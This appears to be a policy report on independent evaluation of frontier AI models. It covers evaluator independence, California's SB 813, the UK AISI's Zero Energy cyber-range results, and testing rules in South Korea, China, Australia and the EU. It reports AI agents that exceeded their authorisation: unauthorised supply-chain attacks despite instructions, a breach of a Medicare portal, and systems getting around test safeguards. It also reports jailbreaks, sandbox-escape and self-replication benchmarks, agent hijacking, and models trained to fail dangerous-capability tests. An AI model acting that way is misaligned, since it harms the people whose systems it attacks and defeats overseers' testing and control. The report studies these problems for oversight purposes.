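Outside evaluations are less useful when evaluators don't feel free to report bad results. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators feel they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, described the same "soft pressure" at a California Senate hearing.

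Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid for their own ratings and could effectively shop for the one they wanted. An AI developer could likewise replace a strict evaluator with a milder one, and outsiders could not easily tell why.

SB 813 addresses part of the problem. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a favourable report. The company can still hire another assessor the next year, which is the pressure that Bauer-Kahan and Saurous describe.

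Evaluators can also depend on developers for resources other than money. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of credits for running AI models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the credits for free. The investigation also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This does not mean METR's findings were biased, but few nonprofits could afford to repeat the work without a developer's help.

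Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. An evaluator's income would then no longer depend on the particular company it evaluates. But if companies chose which evaluators to admit, evaluators would still want to be invited back.

The California expert group proposes that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. It also wants the state to be able to revoke an IVO's licence for lack of independence or technical expertise. Assignment most directly addresses evaluators' fear of losing access, provided that the developer cannot refuse the evaluator assigned to it. But officials would have to know which evaluators are competent. A team new to a model may also elicit less of its capability than one that has tested several earlier versions.

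The group also suggests a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that could eventually make some researchers less dependent on developers' credits. But as long as audits are voluntary, the surcharge would give developers another reason not to buy them.

More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards that protect evaluators' independence. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that developers give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, so that a group that softened its conclusions would risk being contradicted by another. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results, which AB 1405 does not require, so that others can judge the quality of the work.

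People also disagree about how a legal duty would affect the quality of tests. Bauer-Kahan fears that companies may test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

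Both concerns are reasonable. A duty to test stops a developer from skipping a test, but the developer can still run it with weak elicitation. AB 1405 refers auditors to "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist, but there are few such standards for eliciting dangerous abilities.

### The software industry's objections

The lack of settled methods is also the industry's main argument against SB 813. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, sent a letter opposing the bill two weeks before Newsom signed it. The letter called a state scheme for verification organisations premature because California was about to start designating auditors without having decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what an audit should examine. The Alliance also objected that applicants would not need a minimum level of experience, a record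 of similar work or independently validated methods, so a state designation might give credibility to firms that had not earned it.

The Alliance objects to fragmented standards because companies sell the same AI products across state and national borders. If California, Illinois and other states each develop their own criteria, it argues, a developer may have to prove the same thing several times in different ways. The Alliance would prefer accreditation based on international standards, and notes that one joint committee of the international standards bodies has already published more than 20 AI standards.

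SB 813 partly meets this objection. The agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. It must also try to limit duplication, for example by accepting reports that auditors prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. A developer might be able to reuse much of an Illinois audit in California. But "where practicable" leaves the agency free to depart from other standards, and existing international standards mainly cover how organisations manage AI. An agreed international method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon could take years to develop.

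The Alliance also predicted that giving audits weight in lawsuits would make them compulsory in practice. It wanted the law to state that neither the absence of an audit nor a failure to follow an identified standard could by itself establish fault. Under the final text, failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, but companies without an audit have no equally explicit protection. The prediction already looks plausible, because the legal summary published by Mondaq advises investors to ask further questions about any company with no audit record.

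As an alternative, the Alliance recommends risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. Companies already know how to do these, and coordinating them across states costs less. But a company normally carries them out itself, so they would not give outsiders a reason to believe the results.

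## The United Kingdom's state evaluator without legal powers

California regulates private auditors but tests no models itself. In the United Kingdom, a government team tests frontier models, often before release, but no statute requires developers to take part or gives the team power to act on its findings.

### How AISI gets access and what it tests

The government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it. Its mission, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. By the end of 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

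AISI gets unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It depends on developers' consent mainly for closed models, which include the most capable ones, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model. In 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

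AISI's cyber tests include 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish.

AISI tests what models know about chemistry and biology and how well they help with practical work. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models were beating PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant advantage from using models on its core tasks, so the finding about non-experts may hold only for some kinds of laboratory work.

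AISI tests autonomy with one benchmark that measures whether a model could copy itself to other computers, and another that measures whether it can break out of the isolated environment in which testers run it. Its red team tests safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks. Finding one took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later generation, but AISI could still get past some safeguards on every system it tested.

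AISI can publish such findings and discuss them with the developer, but it can't enforce anything. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, pointed out that AISI has no statutory power. British regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release that poses an unacceptable risk.

### The Zero Energy evaluation

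On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers those two OpenAI models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

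The network has three separately administered parts, for general business, management and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of the protections, including a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards each machine. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier ranges, but planted none in Zero Energy.

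Each model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but without login details or internet access. It had to gain control of the research computers by recovering the main administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that attackers can often use in its place. AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance.

The two Astra models worked out for themselves how to get in by forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing the tools they needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

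| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is a small sample but still some evidence of reliability. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of 12 successes is p^12, which is below 5% for any p under about 0.78. The model's true success rate is therefore probably at least 0.78, though only on this network and under these conditions.

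Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public versions have. The protective software ran automatically, but no security team or defensive AI responded to attacks. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The systems' security updates predated September 2026.

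The models also benefited from AISI's misconfiguration of a router, which let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network and so reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise". The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence of whether they can break in. AISI plans to test models from both inside and outside the network in the next version.

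AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could also improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Success on this network may not carry over to a typical company, because the network was small and had no real users or cloud services. But it also lacked the neglected old systems that make many companies easier to attack. The NCSC noted that it may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

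Even with these reservations, the change since spring is large. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.5 was the second, and succeeded in only two of ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy shows less about the model's abilities, because AISI thinks the model might succeed with more time, more computation or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

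AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI now warns that models may surpass new ranges before it finishes building them. Zero Energy can still show whether another model has reached this level, but not how far a model has exceeded it.

### What followed from the result

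AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models are "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy mainly tests the second ability, and only partly, because nobody was defending the network and the models had a head start.

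OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model in mid-November. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November and may have shared its findings with OpenAI privately, but its public report confirming the rating came out about two weeks after the launch.

OpenAI also chose its own precautions. In August it paused some training for two weeks to make its research systems more secure, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It later required isolated test environments and stronger protection of model weights for work on Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the rest, OpenAI also needs monitoring to catch misuse.

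The British government responded through the NCSC, which advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

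The result had no legal consequence for OpenAI. The European Commission could request measures to reduce the risk if it made such a finding in its own evaluation, but no British authority has an equivalent power.

### Access by consent

The main argument for voluntary testing is that it gives AISI access it might not otherwise have. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said AISI gives Britain "special access to American AI models", according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Most of the developers are based abroad, and if Britain made testing compulsory, they could release their models later in Britain or hand over only what the law required.

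Voluntary testing can also be fast. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, just before the launch, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. But four days leave little time to improve elicitation, or to correct a mistake such as the misconfigured router and rerun the test.

Developers may also be more open with a body that can't punish them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company's voluntary work with the two institutes improved security. In its most detailed example, the American institute, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI itself. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI benefits from praising an arrangement that it can leave, but the flaws were real. A company that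 feared a fine might have given the testers less help.

The argument against voluntary testing is that the developer decides which models AISI sees and when, and whether to act on the results. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in simulations with the cyber filters off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unauthorised attack on the simulated software supply chain by getting malicious code into software that others use. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

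OpenAI released the model, which may have been reasonable because its standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. But OpenAI alone decided whether those safeguards were good enough, and it could have released the model even if AISI had strongly disagreed.

Outsiders also can't tell why a model is missing from AISI's published results. So far AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models. If one of them refused or offered a weaker version of its model, AISI could not compel it to cooperate. Public funding frees AISI from the financial pressure that private evaluators face, but AISI still depends on developers for continued access to their models.

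A British statute could give AISI a legal right to test the models that companies sell in Britain, but it could not force the United States to allow access to unreleased ones. On their face, the US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June covered British testers too. Jones said AISI's special access is partly why the British government will want to stay in step with Washington.

Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the jurisdictions they studied had also been set up without the power to act on its findings.

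### The debate over a statute

Pressure for a law was growing before the Zero Energy results. In a House of Commons debate in December 2025, one speaker called for a "strengthened statutory remit" for AISI and a comprehensive AI bill (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). When asked about AI legislation in the House of Lords in July 2026, a minister pointed to AISI's work and a planned bill on regulation for growth (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

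On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later. The same day, speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026).

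A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. High-risk systems could need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a single independent body that would oversee the rules, write codes of practice and impose sanctions.

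The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, so a bill that followed its report might do little about hacking or weapons. The bill would also have to settle who does the testing. If AISI became the regulator, developers might start treating its engineers as investigators. Alternatively, AISI could remain a technical body with a right of access, and the new regulator could decide what to do about its findings. That would preserve some of the present trust, though developers would know that the regulator would receive the results.

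The government has preferred to seek agreement abroad. More than 70 MPs and peers supported a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but the government rejected it in September, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Later that month, Britain did not sign a Finnish-led declaration in which more than 20 countries called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. Jones urged the government to sign it and help broker an agreement with the United States.

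On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four international safeguards to MPs: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on how companies manage risks, and public benefit. He wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit Britain will host in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. AISI is to propose technical standards for the talks, and Burnham offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

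An international agreement could cover developers that have little reason to fear British law, and common standards would spare developers a different test in each country. But if Britain waits for an agreement before legislating, testing there could stay voluntary for at least another year. The NCSC expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, possibly before the summit. Once such a model is public, AISI can test it without anyone's permission, but no British authority can recall copies already downloaded.

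## Testing rules in South Korea, China and other countries

Most governments that have written rules or guidance on testing advanced AI, including Britain's, do not require developers to test. An August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues shows how common this is. South Korea goes further with a legal duty that starts at a compute threshold, as does China with a standard that sets numerical pass marks. Australia plans to require developers to accept independent evaluation.

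### What twenty jurisdictions require

The sample includes the EU, France, Canada, Kenya and Taiwan, but not the United States or China. The researchers chose the jurisdictions to get a regional spread rather than at random, so the results describe only these jurisdictions.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They normally made one record for each relevant section of a document, noting who has to act, when and with what legal force. They recorded a gap only after a complete search, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. A provision counted as evaluation only if it specified what someone should measure or check. For example, a duty to hold a yearly audit did not count if the text did not state what the audit should examine.

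The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and only four of those require an evaluation. The rest are in guidance, strategies and bills. Each section counts once, so a high total reflects detailed documents, not necessarily strong duties. For example, 13 of Australia's 25 provisions come from the state of New South Wales.

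Ninety of the 136 provisions allow self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Another common approach is to set up an institution first and leave the testing requirement for later. Twenty-three provisions set up safety institutes, toolkits or similar programmes without requiring any testing.

Most of the provisions name a kind of test but no benchmark, threshold or condition for failure, so a developer can comply with them whatever its model scores. That may be sensible while test methods are changing quickly, but an official who wants to act on a bad result has to find a standard elsewhere. Safety testing is the most common kind, with 21 provisions. Human uplift studies appear in only two documents, the EU's Code of Practice and a British paper on AISI's methods.

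Schwab and colleagues sort the jurisdictions into four families:

- **Binding duties on developers**, as in the EU
- **Evaluation by the state**, with developers taking part by agreement, as in Japan
- **Published methods** that nobody has to use, as in Singapore
- **Borrowed authority**, where a body uses power it already had over its suppliers or licence holders, as in Australia

Japan also relies on its power as a buyer. A 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI uses check sheets to require testing before release and again after a major update. It binds only companies that sell to the government. But a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a Japanese document may have more effect than its legal status implies. Tillipman expects government purchasing to have a similar effect in the United States.

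Canada is expanding its safety institute, which it has renamed the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. Canada's national research council recently advertised for a team to evaluate frontier models. The country also has a voluntary code for developers, but an expert there said it has little effect because major frontier developers have not signed it.

Singapore has published some of the most practical testing guidance. Its AI Verify framework names specific technical attacks that testers should try, and a 2026 starter kit covers applications built on language models. Developers who use the same published methods get comparable results, but using them is voluntary. Singapore's firmest commitment is a 2023 promise that the government itself will test frontier models. One of its frameworks proposes a basic set of required safety tests and, eventually, accreditation.

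New South Wales requires its agencies to use an assessment framework that covers whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. These are good questions about a frontier model, but an agency that has bought a chatbot has far less access to the model than the developer has, and may have to rely on the developer's answers.

Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would impose binding duties on developers. None has passed, and two Chilean experts expect their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

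### South Korea's duty above 10^26 operations

South Korea passed its framework act on AI in December 2024. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, and officials described its safety duties for frontier AI as a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). South Korea was the first individual country to apply such duties, but the EU's had applied since August 2025.

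The act treats three kinds of AI differently. "High-impact" AI is used where it can significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights, such as in assessing school pupils (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). Generative AI services must meet transparency rules. Article 32 sets safety duties for "high-performance" AI, the category closest to the EU's models with systemic risk.

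The enforcement decree, which fills in the act's details, sets the threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 operations of training compute, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). California uses the same threshold. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* adds that a system falls under the rule only if it also uses cutting-edge technology and presents a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. The science ministry's draft notice on safety also combined compute with risk criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

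The extra conditions partly answer an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute does not reliably predict risk and that Article 32 should drop it as a criterion. Under the combined test, a large but harmless model could be exempt. However, a company may have to assess its model's risk to find out whether the law requires a risk assessment. A dangerous model trained with less compute still falls outside the rule, unless officials designate it under a power that Schwab and colleagues found in the Korean rules.

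Companies with high-performance AI may have to adopt a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life, and report the results to the ministry. The law also applies to foreign systems that affect Korean users or markets. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative, who submits the safety results for them.

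Managing a model's risks normally involves testing it. A company can hardly judge whether its model helps hackers without testing it on hacking tasks. Schwab and colleagues found that South Korea's act does not name any catastrophic risks. The EU's code lists four such risks for every developer to consider, while a Korean developer has more freedom to decide which dangerous abilities to test for.

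Schwab and colleagues place Korea's binding evaluation duty in a different provision, Article 30. They count it and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act as the only two binding provisions that require an evaluation from the model's developer. Their reading of Article 30 is probably wrong. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version of the law titles Article 30 "Support for verification and certification" of AI's safety and trustworthiness, while the titles of Articles 31 and 32 begin with "Obligation".

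An article's title doesn't settle what it requires, but DLA Piper likewise describes support for companies that verify and certify themselves. The study is also inconsistent, because its abstract reports no binding evaluation duty on developers outside the EU. The abstract is probably right, since Korea binds developers through Article 32's duty to manage risk, and the study has a separate category for such duties.

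The study is similarly inconsistent about Taiwan. Its summary table lists evaluation rules there, but its text lists none. The totals may therefore be off by a few, but the main result would still hold, since it matters little whether one or two of the 136 provisions bind the developer of a model.

The ministry can investigate possible breaches of the safety duty and impose sanctions. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes the financial penalties as lower than the EU's. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. If so, no company is likely to pay a fine before late January 2027. Until then, Article 32 will mainly give the ministry information.

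### China's pass marks

China has regulated generative AI services since 2023 through interim measures. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures contain little about how to test a model, and technical documents supply the practical detail, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains. One from February 2024 covered question banks and tests of refusals, and became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025.

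State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is the text of that standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in a model's output, in five groups:

- violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods (8 risks)
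- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or occupation (9)
- commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or invasion of privacy (7)
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information (2)

The tester then needs three sets of questions. The first tests whether the model produces any of the 31 kinds of content, the second contains questions it should refuse, and the third contains questions it should answer. Many questions in the third set cover sensitive subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss them at all.

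| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of content | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

For the content test, people and software each check the answers to at least 1,000 questions. The standard requires at least 90% of the answers to pass each check, before any filter changes the model's output. The question banks should cover every language and type of output that the service offers, and testers should update them at least once a month.

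A model that answers 1,000 questions may therefore give up to 100 answers with prohibited content and still pass. It must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% will still reach 90% by chance about one time in six, if the tester draws 1,000 questions at random from a very large bank.

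The refusal tests limit errors in both directions, which suits a propensity, since a service that refused everything would be safe but useless.

The standard sets the number of questions but not their difficulty. If providers write their own banks, one could use blunt questions that any model would refuse and another could use subtle ones, so both could report 96% without being equally safe. The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and then test it again. If the final test reuses those questions, the model may score well only because it has learned them.

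These pass marks are unusual in AI regulation, but they measure the content of a model's answers far more than its dangerous abilities. The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to help make a biological weapon or break into a network. Some dangerous instructions might count as content prohibited by law, but the tests are not designed to elicit the model's full ability. A model that is very capable at hacking could pass if it refused the right questions and its answers were acceptable, while a much weaker model could fail because it made too many offensive remarks.

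Officials can also set a pass mark more easily for content than for biological risk. The state has already listed the kinds of material it doesn't want, and a reviewer can read an answer and decide whether it contains any of them. For biological risk, officials would have to decide how much help is too much and who might use it, and show that a test score measures that help.

The standard's legal force is also limited, because "GB/T" marks a recommended standard rather than a compulsory one. Providers still have good reason to follow it, since it is intended to support registration and serves as a reference for regulators. The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the refusal rates and the sizes of the banks are in an appendix "for reference". According to a note in the English translation, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese AI companies compete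 and how fast they release models. Several of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, helped draft the standard.

### Australia's plan for independent evaluation

In 2025 Australia dropped plans for a dedicated AI act, choosing to rely on existing laws and voluntary standards. It changed course in July 2026, when the government announced a set of Australian AI Standards. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the government expected to bring legislation to parliament in early 2027. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* presented the standards as a way to share AI's benefits and keep Australians safe.

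An incident then made AI safety a much larger part of the plan. On 18 June an OpenAI agent had got into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that OpenAI told the government only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident unacceptable.

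A parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models trained in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents.

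On 10 November the Australian government announced that companies with frontier models would have to allow independent evaluation to operate there. They would also have to manage security and serious risks, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. In a joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, ministers promised "significant penalties" for companies that do not comply.

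No bill exists yet. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the announcement includes no start date or threshold for deciding which companies are covered. The announcement also leaves open what an independent evaluation involves. A company might comply by giving an evaluator a few days with the public version of its model, or it might have to provide the records of its own tests and a version of the model without safeguards.

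Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A new regulator would enforce the rules, keeping enforcement separate from testing, as Britain could also do. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do the job and how anyone would know they were capable.

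The committee's final report gives more detail in its 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), it envisages evaluators who work inside a developer and have "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. Such an evaluator might have seen early warnings that no test of a finished model would reveal, like the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

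The leading developers train their models mainly in the United States and China, where Australia has no power to place anyone. The committee suggests that companies training abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend on those institutes' access, which in Britain and the United States is based on voluntary agreements. Australia's own leverage is that it can close its market to a company that refuses.

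The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalizing a company on the basis of certain information it is required to report. This protection would reduce the company's incentive to withhold its test results. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence. The government's announcement did not mention the protection, although the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore something similar.

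### The joint statement on independent testing

Albanese was also among the first leaders to back an international call for compulsory testing. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's President Alexander Stubb launched with Norway's prime minister on 21 September, responds to AI systems that got around the safeguards on their tests and exploited vulnerabilities. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it at its launch, according to the Finnish announcement. In October, Jefferson Public Radio reported that, according to Finland's foreign ministry, nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement on independent evaluation, which is probably the same document.

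According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders ask developers to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluators. They ask members of the United Nations to explore creating a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when a model crosses a defined capability threshold.

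The statement is not binding and does not define those thresholds. It also goes well beyond most signatories' own laws. The leaders of Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa signed it, but none had a binding requirement to evaluate AI models in July. Schwab and colleagues found that South Africa had no rules on general-purpose AI in the areas they studied, after the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April.

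A common position could still help such countries, because a developer can more easily ignore one small market than thirty. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to persuade the largest companies to follow the statement's guidelines. But the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, were not among the original signatories. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks it will be very hard to create an international framework for evaluating commercial AI until the United States has its own.

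## European Union grants and contracts for evaluation methods

The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, and it pays for research into better tests. In 2025 it offered €7 million in research grants for new evaluation methods and about €9 million in contracts for experts to help the AI Office assess risks. In July 2026 the European Commission promised to support a new evaluation capacity inside the EU in 2027.

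### The Horizon Europe call

The grants come from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme. Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a page run by a network of national advisers on EU funding, gives the text and results of the call, which was open from 10 June to 2 October 2025. Applicants had to work on at least one of three things:

- ways to identify and forecast "emergent" capabilities, meaning abilities that earlier or smaller models lacked
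- tests of abilities that have a large economic impact or could be misused, for example to build weapons or attack computer systems
- techniques that explain what happens inside a model when a new ability appears

Projects should also produce example benchmarks that uncover hidden abilities in trained models. The stated aims include helping the AI Office evaluate models to enforce the AI Act and making it easier for developers to evaluate their own models.

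These two aims conflict to some extent. Projects normally have to publish their results openly, though they can restrict access for a legitimate reason. If the AI Office's benchmark is public, a developer could train its model on it or, if the benchmark tests dangerous abilities, train the model to fail it.

The topic attracted 28 proposals, and the Commission funded two. It was one of seven topics in a larger call, and another covered new ways for general-purpose models to learn.

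| | Assessing general-purpose models | Learning strategies for general-purpose models | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | €7 million | €30 million | €132 million |
| Proposals evaluated | 28 | 22 | 500 |
| Above the quality threshold | 20 | 14 | 300 |
| Amount those proposals requested | €75.2 million | €202.1 million | €1,537 million |
| Proposals funded | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The 20 proposals above the threshold requested about €3.8 million each on average, and the budget covered 9% of the total. A proposal needed 14.5 points out of 15 to win. Seven scored 14 or more, and five of those were not funded, although the Commission put one proposal on a reserve list. A larger budget would therefore have funded more research that reviewers considered good. It might not have produced ten times as many useful methods, since some proposals probably overlapped and a project can fail even if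 its proposal was good.

On this topic, 7% of applicants won funding, compared with 4% across the whole call. The number of grants was small because of the budget the European Commission had set in advance. The call is part of GenAI4EU, an initiative to develop generative AI and spread its use in European industry. The Commission planned close to €700 million for the initiative, and about 1% of that went to research into assessing the models. However, evaluation research is cheaper than building models. The 14 good proposals on learning strategies asked for an average of more than €14 million each.

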